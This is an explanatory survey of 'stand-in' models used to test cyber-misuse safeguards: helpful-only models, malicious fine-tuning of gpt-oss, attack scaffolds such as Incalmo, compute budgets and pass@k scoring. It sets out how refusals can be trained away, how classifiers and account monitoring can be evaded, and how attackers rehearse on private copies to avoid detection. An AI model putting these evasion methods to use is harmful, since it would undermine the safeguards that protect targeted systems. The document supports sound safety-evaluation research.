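# Cyber-offense stand-in models for testing cyber misuse safeguards

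## What a cyber stand-in is and what it is meant to show

Companies that develop large language models add safeguards to make it harder to use the models to break into computer systems. They tune these safeguards on their current model, but the safeguards also have to work on the next one, which will probably be better at cyberattacks. To test the safeguards ahead of time, a developer can use a cyber stand-in, which is a model modified or chosen to play the part of a more capable or less restrained one.

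Cyber ability can differ widely between one model and the next. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which the solver looks for a string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Three months leaves little time to rebuild a safeguard, so OpenAI began to plan as though every new model could reach the "High" level in its risk policy. A model at that level can write working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws that nobody has yet reported, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants.

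### A bug that crashes a program

One small example illustrates most of the security vocabulary. Suppose a photo viewer sets aside room for a 100-character caption and never checks the length. When someone opens a picture with a 5,000-character caption, the extra text overwrites memory that the program needs for other things, and the viewer crashes. The missing check is a bug. It is also a vulnerability, because an outsider can trigger the crash by sending someone such a picture.

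The picture with the overlong caption is a proof of concept (PoC), a minimal input showing that someone can trigger the vulnerability. The viewer's maintainers want it so they can reproduce the crash and check their fix. An exploit is code that uses the same flaw for an attacker's goal, such as running commands on the computer of whoever opens the picture. Getting from a PoC to an exploit can be hard, and many crashes never lead to one. A tester can judge either a PoC or an exploit by running it against a copy of the viewer (an execution check), or can just read it and decide whether it looks right.

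To turn the viewer into a CTF challenge, an examiner installs it on a spare machine, hides a string in a file there and asks the solver to retrieve the string by exploiting the flaw. A cyber range is larger. It might be an emulated office network of a dozen machines, one of which runs the viewer, and the solver has to break in through the viewer and then move across to the other machines. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, describes known weaknesses of both. A CTF challenge gives the model an explicit target, while a real attacker works under much vaguer conditions, and the solutions to public challenges may be in the model's training data. Cyber ranges usually have no defenders.

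### The safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures developers use to prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A developer could run a stand-in against any of four such safeguards.

Refusals are trained into the model. Developers show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then reward it for answers that fit the policy (reinforcement learning, or RL), until it declines to write ransomware but will still explain how to defend against it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this training changes the model's surface behavior but not its underlying ability. Further training can remove the refusals, and a prompt written for the purpose, called a jailbreak, can get around them.

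A misuse classifier is a separate system that reads the user's prompts, the model's outputs or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and blocks or flags dangerous use. Cyber misuse is hard to classify because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out. A system can also reroute flagged requests instead of refusing them. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber skill.

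Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's requests. It can reveal someone who spends an hour asking about increasingly specific attack techniques, even if no single prompt triggers a classifier. The developer can then warn the user or suspend or ban the account. Bans are hard to test alongside other defenses because testers who keep losing accounts have little time left to probe those defenses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding the time they would have lost to their recorded time. A separate team estimates that lost time by trying to get past the identity checks.

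A trusted-access program gives vetted users cyber capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else. Such programs are needed, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), because a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" can serve a repair or an attack, and the wording alone doesn't show which. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known vulnerability. Default GPT-5.5 declines to write a working proof-of-concept exploit for it, but verified defenders get one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers for specialized work under stronger verification, will also try the attack on a live target.

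### Four kinds of stand-in

The simplest stand-in is a model without its refusals, usually called a helpful-only model. It has no new skills, but it answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, which is enough to make it useful for testing the safeguards outside the model. If the model refuses, no dangerous answer reaches the classifier that checks its outputs, so the developer can't learn whether the classifier would catch one.

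Fine-tuning on security tasks makes the model more skilled at them. The developer trains the model on examples of successful attacks in a test environment, or lets it attempt CTF challenges and rewards it for solving them. OpenAI uses the term malicious fine-tuning (MFT) for training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) applied MFT to gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

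Making a model more permissive does not necessarily make it more skilled. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber for additional cyber capabilities, but it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and does not expect it to beat plain GPT-5.5 on every cyber evaluation. OpenAI built both models much as one would build a stand-in, but released them to vetted defenders as working tools rather than to test safeguards.

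A developer can also improve the software around a model without changing the model's weights. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For offensive work, the tools might include a command line or pwntools, a programming kit for writing exploits; the Frontier Model Forum names both. The developer can also add retrieval, which lets the model look things up in a collection of documents. A model that can read a description of the photo viewer's flaw might produce the same exploit that a stronger model would work out unaided. Because every developer picks its own tools, one company's scores are hard to compare with another's.

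Finally, the stand-in can be another existing model, weaker or stronger than the one in preparation. Anthropic publicly used a weaker one, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). The company was holding back a more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would try new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. It released Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber requests and hoped to use what it learned to prepare a broad release of Mythos-class models. A developer might also use a stronger stand-in, running an unreleased model behind the safeguards meant for a weaker public one as a deliberately harder test.

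### Two questions

Developers use stand-ins to estimate how capable an attacker could make a model and to test whether a safeguard would still block what such a model produces. Most published work deals with capability. Its results are not evidence about whether a safeguard would block the output, though readers can easily mistake them for it.

To measure capability, a tester gives the stand-in a set of tasks and counts how many it solves. This doesn't involve a safeguard, but it does require assumptions about the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed twelve companies' safety policies and found that many leave the attacker vague. Some mention only a "low-skilled" actor. The AI company Magic is unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Wallace and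 colleagues also assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions, plus the skill to run RL on a large model, and would have needed a different stand-in for a different attacker.

The number of attempts matters as much as the budget. Security evaluations often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task on each independent try. Its expected pass@5 is 1 − 0.95^5, about 23%, and its expected pass@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, over 99%. The same model can look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on how much time and money evaluators assume an attacker has. According to Zhang, existing policies leave open whether to allow 5 attempts or 100.

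To measure blocking, the tester puts the stand-in behind the safeguard and counts what gets through, along with how much legitimate work the safeguard stops. Clymer and colleagues describe a fuller version for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people whose job is to get past the safeguards, tries to get the model to fulfill them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the version without safeguards would have given, so the helpful-only model serves as the baseline even in a test of blocking. The developer then uses the curve to estimate how many would-be attackers the extra hours would deter.

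Measuring the stand-in's capability can't replace measuring how well the classifier blocks its answers, or vice versa. Solving 80% of CTF challenges shows how capable the stand-in is but not whether the classifier works, and a 99% block rate against a weak stand-in mostly shows that the classifier can stop weak answers. For open-weight models, capability is nearly all that matters, because the developer's classifiers and account bans no longer apply once someone runs a downloaded copy.

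### The resemblance assumption

A blocking test with a stand-in relies on the assumption that the stand-in's outputs resemble the future model's in the respects the safeguard reacts to. They need not be similar in other respects. For example, if the safeguard reacts only to the finished exploit, a stand-in for a model that discovers vulnerabilities does not have to discover any, as long as it can write an exploit that looks right.

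The kind of resemblance that matters therefore depends on the safeguard. A classifier that checks outputs needs realistic outputs. For one that checks only prompts, the choice of model doesn't matter in a single question and answer, since the user writes the prompt. In a long session, though, the model's input also includes its own earlier work and the results of its commands, and a model that is better at attacks would produce different text. For account monitoring, the pace and order of requests matter more than the wording of any single request.

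Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, are the hardest safeguards to test with a stand-in. A stand-in might write the same exploit as the future model but have different internal states while doing so, particularly if it looked the answer up or was trained narrowly on attacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, probes also typically need retraining for each new model version. A pass with a stand-in would therefore be evidence about the method of building the probe, but only weak evidence about the probe eventually used on the future model.

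Safeguards can fail when their inputs differ from the data they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. New probe designs helped with length, but broad reliability also required training on varied data, and attackers who adapted to the probes still got through. This was not a stand-in test, because it used only one model, but length also changes from one model to the next. OpenAI describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or days. A stand-in that carries out only short attacks would not show whether a safeguard fails on longer ones.

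Ordinary safeguard tests depend on a weaker version of the same assumption. Clymer and colleagues require that the model behave in the evaluation as it will in deployment, and they ask the developer to bound the risk about a month ahead. They assume that the model evaluated is the model deployed. A stand-in test extends the inference to a different model, which the developer may not have finished training.

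Opus 4.7 is a stand-in only in a loose sense. Its cyber abilities fall short of Mythos Preview's, and Anthropic experimented during training with ways to reduce them selectively. Results on false alarms probably carry over fairly well to a stronger model, since defenders will keep asking for much the same things. Success at blocking carries over less well, because attackers may fail partly due to Opus 4.7's own limits. If they get useful work out of it despite the blocks, however, Anthropic has good reason to expect trouble with a Mythos-class model behind the same blocks.

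## From refusal tests to tests of what an attacker could add, 2023 to mid-2025

In 2023 and 2024, researchers usually assessed how dangerous a language model would be if a cyberattacker used it by testing the model as its developer had released it. Some asked it for help with attacks and counted refusals, while others asked it security questions and counted correct answers. They took frequent refusals or poor knowledge of hacking as signs of low risk, although an attacker can retrain a model, give it better tools or let it try the same task dozens of times. By mid-2025, several teams had measured how much difference each of these makes.

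### Refusals and exam questions

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) was the first edition of Meta's security test suite for coding models. Offensive security specialists wrote sentence fragments, the team combined them into requests for help with attacks, and a language model made the requests more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. One was a request for a script that scans a network for services an attacker could take over remotely.

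A second language model then judged whether each answer would help an attacker. It judged 53% of answers helpful, averaged over seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. Of the answers it judged helpful, 94% were, and it caught 84% of all the helpful answers. If those rates hold across the whole test, the true share of helpful answers is about 59% (0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84).

More seriously, a model can do well on this test either by refusing or by being too weak to write anything useful. Bhatt and colleagues found that models with more coding skill complied more often, which could mean they refused less or just that their code was better. The judge only read the answers, so the results don't show how many scripts would have worked. The team also acknowledged that an attacker could split a plan into harmless-looking requests, which a test of openly malicious prompts would miss.

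Refusal rates from different tests are also hard to compare. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen sets of malicious coding prompts from 2023 to 2025, including CyberSecEval. The sets ranged from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and Young and Moody declined to pool the results because the tests measured different things. In their own unpublished work, they found that thirteen coding models refused nearly every request to explain something harmful, such as how a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes) works. The same models' refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower for requests to write the program. A set made up mostly of requests for explanations could therefore make a model look much safer than a set made up mostly of requests for code.

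Knowledge tests avoid the problem of refusals, but a model can know what a buffer overflow is and still fail to exploit one. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help with misuse, including cyberattacks, and paired the measurement with unlearning, a way of removing such knowledge from a trained model. Young and Moody left tests of this kind out of their review because nobody can run a multiple-choice answer as a program. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, object that scores on such tests change with the format of the prompt and poorly reflect real conditions.

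### Fine-tuning on security data

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it will behave after further training. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) built a dataset of 54,928 instructions and responses on security topics, 35% about malware and 25% about phishing and other ways of manipulating people. Some of it was ordinary teaching material, and some described attacks, with pseudocode instead of working malicious code. They fine-tuned seven open models on the dataset, from the small Phi 3 Mini to Llama 2 70B, taking less than two days for each.

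To measure safety, they ran 275 adversarial attacks based on the OWASP Top 10, an industry list of weaknesses in applications built on language models, and scored each model from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure). Every model's score fell in every category. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the steepest drops, from 0.95 to 0.15, in resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates the model's input to change its behavior. Meanwhile, the seven models gained an average of 14 percentage points on CyberMetric, a test of 10,000 security questions.

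By the standards of 2023, a couple of days of training made these models less safe and better informed. Neither measurement is quite what it appears to be, though I think many readers would conclude that this description is roughly right.

The OWASP list covers much more than help for attackers, including false information and runaway output, so a lower score shows a general loss of robustness. The gains on CyberMetric are uneven. Phi 3 Mini rose from about 5% to 19%, which is still less than random guessing would usually score on a multiple-choice test. This suggests that some of its gain came from learning to answer in a form the graders could read. ElZemity and colleagues didn't test whether the models had become better at carrying out attacks, and they didn't run any of them against a misuse classifier.

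In a follow-up, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) tried to keep the safety scores from falling. They had another model reword every pair in the dataset to add misuse warnings, statements about the law and an explanation of the defensive purpose, while keeping the technical content. They then fine-tuned four models on the original data and, separately, on the reworded data, and measured how often each version failed a different set of safety tests.

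| Failure rate, Mistral 7B | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. With the reworded data, failure rates were lower than those of the untouched model in six of seven categories, all but misinformation. Despite its name, the poisoning row matters most for cyber misuse because it includes requests for malware, along with tests for toxic language. ElZemity and colleagues conclude that rewording preserves technical usefulness, but they give no capability scores for the models trained on reworded data, so any loss of skill is unknown.

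The result means that developers building stand-ins can get very different behavior from two training sets with similar technical content. A developer who fine-tunes on security lessons full of warnings may get a model that still refuses, and would then learn little about the classifier behind it.

### Adding tools

An attacker can also improve a model's scaffold without changing the model itself. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each. A system succeeded if it reached at least one important machine or data file in at least one of five tries of up to 75 minutes each.

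Their best baseline was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line and a prompt written with help from an expert at a leading AI company. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. In logs from a smaller group of networks, the team found that 47% to 90% of what such systems did was irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. The systems also got commands wrong and produced too much output. In one run, Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands, one of which returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

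Incalmo, the team's own scaffold, handles most of this work for the model. The model chooses a general step, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and separate programs, most of which don't use a language model, turn that step into commands and run them. Another component records the machines, accounts and weaknesses found so far. The model can query this record, so its prompt doesn't have to hold every result. Other components work out possible routes through the network and maintain connections to the machines already taken over.

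With the same Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five tries. It captured every important target on only 9 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered on ten of the networks. When models had to choose among 19 low-level actions instead of the general steps, none succeeded on any network. Without access to the stored record and the route finder, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Model size mattered less. Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, compared with two for larger models with a command line.

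Incalmo could help a weak model stand in for a stronger one, but its model doesn't write the exploits. The programs around it fetch known ones from a library, while the model produces a plan that might look much like a network administrator's to-do list. A stronger future model working alone would write the exploit itself. A classifier that reads the model's outputs would therefore see less incriminating text in a test with Incalmo than it would from the future model, and a miss might reflect the scaffold more than the safeguard. The test would still be realistic for an attacker who uses such a scaffold.

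No published test from this period seems to have measured how well a misuse classifier blocks a model with tools like these. The closest thing is a footnote in which Singer and colleagues report that they couldn't evaluate OpenAI's o-series or GPT-5 models because a safeguard on the public service stopped them from carrying out attacks. The team didn't count blocked requests or try to get around the safeguard.

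### An attacker with eight GPU-hours

Wei and colleagues studied what an attacker could do without expert help, whereas Singer and colleagues had supplied a good deal of expertise along with their tools. Wei and colleagues assumed the attacker had eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-center chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could use the model's own output and feedback from the tasks. The study excluded stronger models and human hints because they would make it harder to tell how much of the risk came from the model itself.

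Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is easy to recognize. Either the program has found the hidden string or it hasn't, so it can keep trying until something works, and the money to be made from real attacks can justify the cost of computing. How often it can retry depends on the target. An attacker who has copied the target program to their own computer can start afresh as often as they like, which Wei and colleagues call a non-stateful environment. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, meaning earlier attempts change what happens next. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets only one attempt there.

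They tested five ways to improve an agent, the combination of a model and its scaffold:

| Method | What changes | Needs fresh starts on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The number of separate attempts | Yes |
| More rounds | The number of steps allowed in each attempt | No |
| Prompt refinement | The task prompt, which the model revises after each failure | Yes |
| Self-training | The model, fine-tuned on its own successes at practice tasks | No |
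| Workflow refinement | The scaffold, which the model redesigns using practice scores | No |

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of challenges from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues discarded ten broken tasks and kept 54 for practice and 36 for the test.

For repeated sampling, they normally ran the agent 12 times on each task. If c of those runs succeeded, they estimated pass@k as 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in 12 runs, for example, pass@1 is 25% and pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or about 62%. This formula doesn't work for prompt refinement because each attempt depends on the last, so they instead counted the tasks solved within k attempts.

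The main result is a relative improvement of more than 40% within the budget. The original agent solved 58% of the tasks on a single try, so a 40% improvement would raise that to about 81%. The gain is therefore at least 23 percentage points, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

Much of that gain is available only to an attacker who can start over. The 58% is for one attempt, while the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the result does not mean the model became 40% more skilled. If every task had the same 58% chance on each independent try, a second try would raise the expected score to 1 − 0.42², or 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than this, and Wei and colleagues found diminishing returns.

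Prompt refinement worked best. The budget of eight GPU-hours was enough for 33 ordinary attempts of up to 20 rounds each or 15 attempts with a revised prompt, and the 15 were more effective. Self-training used more compute, 7.1 GPU-hours, although the model learned from only 33 successful practice runs and improved on the test tasks as well. Training it for longer made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of trying many times. Redesigning the scaffold took about two GPU-hours per revision, and the budget allowed roughly three revisions. Against a stateful target, an attacker can use only these slower methods and longer attempts, and allowing more than 40 rounds brought no further gain.

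Earlier evaluations had explored little of this. Wei and colleagues compared seven of them, most by academic researchers. The two from developers were OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, which allowed 12 attempts, and Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which allowed 30. None of the seven tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. Abramovich and colleagues gave their agent, EnIGMA, interactive tools but varied none of the five.

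These results all measure capability. Wei and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own machines, with no classifier or account monitoring to get past. An attacker using a company's service could make 660 calls to the model for a single task (33 attempts of 20 rounds), which might make the attack easier for account monitoring to spot, but they didn't test this.

### Do the gains carry over to harder targets?

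High school challenges are a weak basis for claims about corporate networks. Wei and colleagues also used two harder sets: 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition and the 40 in Cybench, which come from four other competitions. Allowing more attempts and more rounds raised scores on both. But Wei and colleagues didn't report results for the other three methods on these sets, and the 40% figure applies only to InterCode.

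There is no reason to expect the same percentage elsewhere. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent try has an 82% chance of solving it at least once in 33 tries. If the chance per try is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 33 tries is only about 3%. The relative gain is larger in the second case, more than thirtyfold, but the attacker still nearly always fails. If the model lacks a skill the task requires, its chance may be zero however many times it tries.

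Self-training has a similar limit because it needs successes to learn from, whereas prompt refinement can use failures. The model solved enough of the 54 practice tasks to produce 33 usable runs, but a model that never breaks into a hard target produces none. An attacker could train the model on easier targets instead, though Wei and colleagues didn't test whether that training helps with much harder ones.

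Incalmo is better evidence that cheap additions can matter on larger targets, since it took the same model from 3 networks to 37. But it has built-in expertise that Wei and colleagues' attacker must do without. Its test networks also had no defenders, and its attacks relied on known vulnerabilities, so it doesn't settle what would happen against a company that patches its systems and watches for intruders.

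The small budget, however, means the result may understate what an attacker could gain. Wei and colleagues chose eight GPU-hours to show how little an attacker needs, and they point out that a more determined one could add web browsing, human advice or RL. Wallace and colleagues applied RL to gpt-oss in August 2025, and other teams trained models on verified vulnerabilities in 2026. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has. On a hard target, this would be more informative than applying the 40% figure, because it would reveal whether the agent needed more attempts or lacked the skill.

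## August 2025: OpenAI trains an open-weight model to attack

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, making one version as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in cyberattacks. Other developers of open-weight models had estimated the possible harm from refusal rates.

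The cyber model was only slightly better at hacking than the model it was trained from. How reassuring that is depends on what kind of attacker OpenAI was imitating and how hard it tried.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good software for RL, the ability to collect training data on harmful skills, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. That budget is at least 27,000 times the $36 that Wei and colleagues allowed. The attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since someone who could would have little use for OpenAI's weights.

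The team expects most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups that use AI to run more operations than their staff could manage. For that, a model has to do much of the work itself, not just help a hacker write code faster. The team therefore tested whether its model could use tools to carry out attacks.

To imitate this attacker, the team used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, along with OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods. Few attackers have comparable tools, so if OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss dangerous this way, a less skilled group with a similar budget would probably fail too.

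The assumption leaves out some people who might retrain the model for good reasons. Wallace and colleagues note that training for ordinary security work could also make a model better at attacks. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, says nobody asked it to consider an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. A security company could do the same, which would let attackers use the retrained model without paying for the training.

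### Building the cyber model

The team first used RL to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The team tested this helpful-only version separately, which let them distinguish the effect of removing refusals from that of teaching the model to hack.

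For the cyber model, the team added RL on 264 CTF challenges. Some came from high school and college competitions, and others had no assigned difficulty. The challenges covered codebreaking, taking programs apart to see how they work, attacking running programs and websites, and examining digital evidence. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard security tools installed, alternating between reasoning, running commands and reading the output.

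It could also browse the web, where people often publish solutions to CTF challenges. A model that learned to look them up would get high scores without learning to hack. The team had o3, another OpenAI model, search several times for websites with solutions or source code, and blocked every site it found. The team also blocked pages containing a challenge's hidden string and most pages containing a challenge's name. They saw no cases of cheating.

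The team kept two sets of challenges out of the training data. It used Cybench, minus a few challenges that overlapped with its other sets, to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level CTFs for the final test. It reported no scores for the cyber model on high school or college challenges because the model had trained on them.

The final test also included five cyber ranges. In the hardest, an emulated online shop, the model has to move between several machines using an unprotected server, leaked login details and a flaw that lets visitors run database commands through the shop's website. Of the other four, one requires gaining higher privileges in a small network, and another requires setting up a remote-control channel to an isolated machine. The team acknowledges that even the shop is simpler than a real company's network.

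The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be well below its High level for cyber. The team used the ordinary public version because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests. The team had no human comparison group but expected that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs. It considered the tests more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, since a model that fails them probably lacks skills it would need to attack on its own, but one that passes might still fall short of High.

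### What a pass@12 score means

OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), explains how it scored the CTFs. Each model attempted each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. With the usual formula, a few successes are enough to bring a challenge's score close to 100%:

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
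|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | over 99.9% |

For a challenge with one success in 16 attempts, the formula gives the probability that a random choice of 12 attempts includes the successful one, which is 12/16, or 75%. A model that solved every challenge exactly once in 16 attempts would therefore score 75% overall, even though about 94% of its attempts failed.

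This suits an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts. It also means training can make a model much more reliable without raising its pass@12 score much. If training raised the number of successes on a challenge from 4 to 12, pass@1 would triple, but pass@12 would hardly move. Pass@12 rises mostly when the model starts solving challenges it had never or almost never solved.

### Slight gains and a row of zeros

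On the professional CTFs, the cyber model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but the difference fell within the confidence intervals. In the model card, it scored 3 percentage points below o3, so the training produced a model roughly as good as one OpenAI already offered to the public.

Wallace and colleagues describe the intervals as 95% intervals but computed them from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers only 90%. Proper 95% intervals would be wider, so the gain would still fall inside them. The team calculated the intervals by resampling the attempts on each challenge while keeping the challenges fixed, so they don't reflect the chance that a different set of professional challenges would have suited the cyber model better or worse. The result is compatible with no improvement, but also with a modest one that the test was too noisy to detect.

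The cyber ranges can't settle the matter, because every model, including o3, scored 0% on them without hints. The two documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints, which gave a rough plan of the attack. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies that some then succeeded. According to the model card, no model solved any range even with hints. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's from the released one, which might explain the difference.

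A score of zero is good evidence that these models weren't close to being reliable autonomous attackers, but weaker evidence against rare successes. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and a model with a 1% chance of completing a particular range on each trial would fail all 30 about 74% of the time. The zeros also don't show whether the cyber model got further through the attacks than the original did before failing.

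The team then tried other ways of improving the scores. It used SFT to train gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3. This didn't help, and neither did having gpt-oss first reword the examples in its own style. The team also tried a scaffold that has the model propose several possible next commands at each step and pick the best. None of this added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3.

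### How 367 attempts would look to a defender

An attacker could also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional CTFs. They got this number by fitting a curve to the scores they had:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α (alpha) describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 20%, four independent attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. If α is 0.5, four attempts count as only two independent ones (4^0.5 = 2), and the chance of at least one success falls to 36%. The lower figure is more realistic for a model that tends to repeat its mistakes.

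The estimate is rough, and the team calls the method naive. If the team fitted the curve to the 16 attempts per challenge described in the model card, it extrapolated to more than twenty times that number. The formula also approaches 100% as k grows, so the estimate depends on every challenge being solvable with enough attempts. If some challenges require a skill that gpt-oss lacks, 367 is too low, and 75% may be unreachable. According to one caption in the paper, reaching 50% would also take hundreds of attempts. By the formula, though, 50% would take at most half as many attempts as 75%, or about 184.

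Needing 367 attempts is less of an obstacle when defenders can't see them. An attacker with a private copy of the photo viewer can fail hundreds of times without its maintainers knowing. Wallace and colleagues give the similar example of searching open-source code for vulnerabilities, and they think a well-funded group could afford this many attempts.

On a company's live network, each failed attempt may leave a trace. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing any one attempt, they have an 11% chance of noticing at least one of 12 and a 97% chance of noticing at least one of 367. Once they notice, they can block the attacker or fix the weakness. Wallace and colleagues therefore expect the number of attempts needed to deter attackers who want to stay hidden.

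This protects live systems only partly, because an attacker can do much of the work in private. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, then builds a copy of it to practice on. Someone who knows that a company uses the photo viewer could make all 367 attempts on their own copy and send the company only the picture that worked. Needing so many attempts is still an obstacle in the parts of an attack that nobody can rehearse, such as finding a way through a network whose layout the attacker doesn't know.

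### Why the training helped so little

The biology model improved mostly because it stopped refusing and got better at browsing. Neither change helped the cyber model much. According to Wallace and colleagues, the original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. This shows only that it was willing to do CTF challenges, exercises that people also solve for fun. It might have been more likely to refuse if an attacker had asked it to break into a named hospital.

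The team used another model to judge the cyber model's browsing, and it found that the cyber model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something that helped it make progress in only 4%. Blocking the sites with published solutions presumably removed some of the most useful pages, but leaving them open would have let the model look up the answers instead of solving the problems.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model started commands that ran too long, got the time limits on its tools wrong, or produced tool calls the software couldn't read. It abandoned promising approaches and guessed the answer. In the cyber ranges, it used the hints poorly. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work with tools on long tasks, so the team wasn't surprised that training on 264 security challenges didn't fix these problems.

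This explanation is plausible but less reassuring than the scores. If the model mostly lacks general competence, a later model that manages its time and tools better could be more dangerous without any training on attacks. A better scaffold might also help the current model, as Incalmo helped Claude Sonnet 4. Wallace and colleagues cite the work on Incalmo and acknowledge that their own tools were simpler.

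They also admit that the training data was fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. It had plenty of codebreaking challenges but no real-world zero-days, vulnerabilities the software's makers don't yet know about. A well-funded attacker would surely want to train on real vulnerabilities, and later work did so. The team also suggests that using specialized security software or combining several models might have raised the scores.

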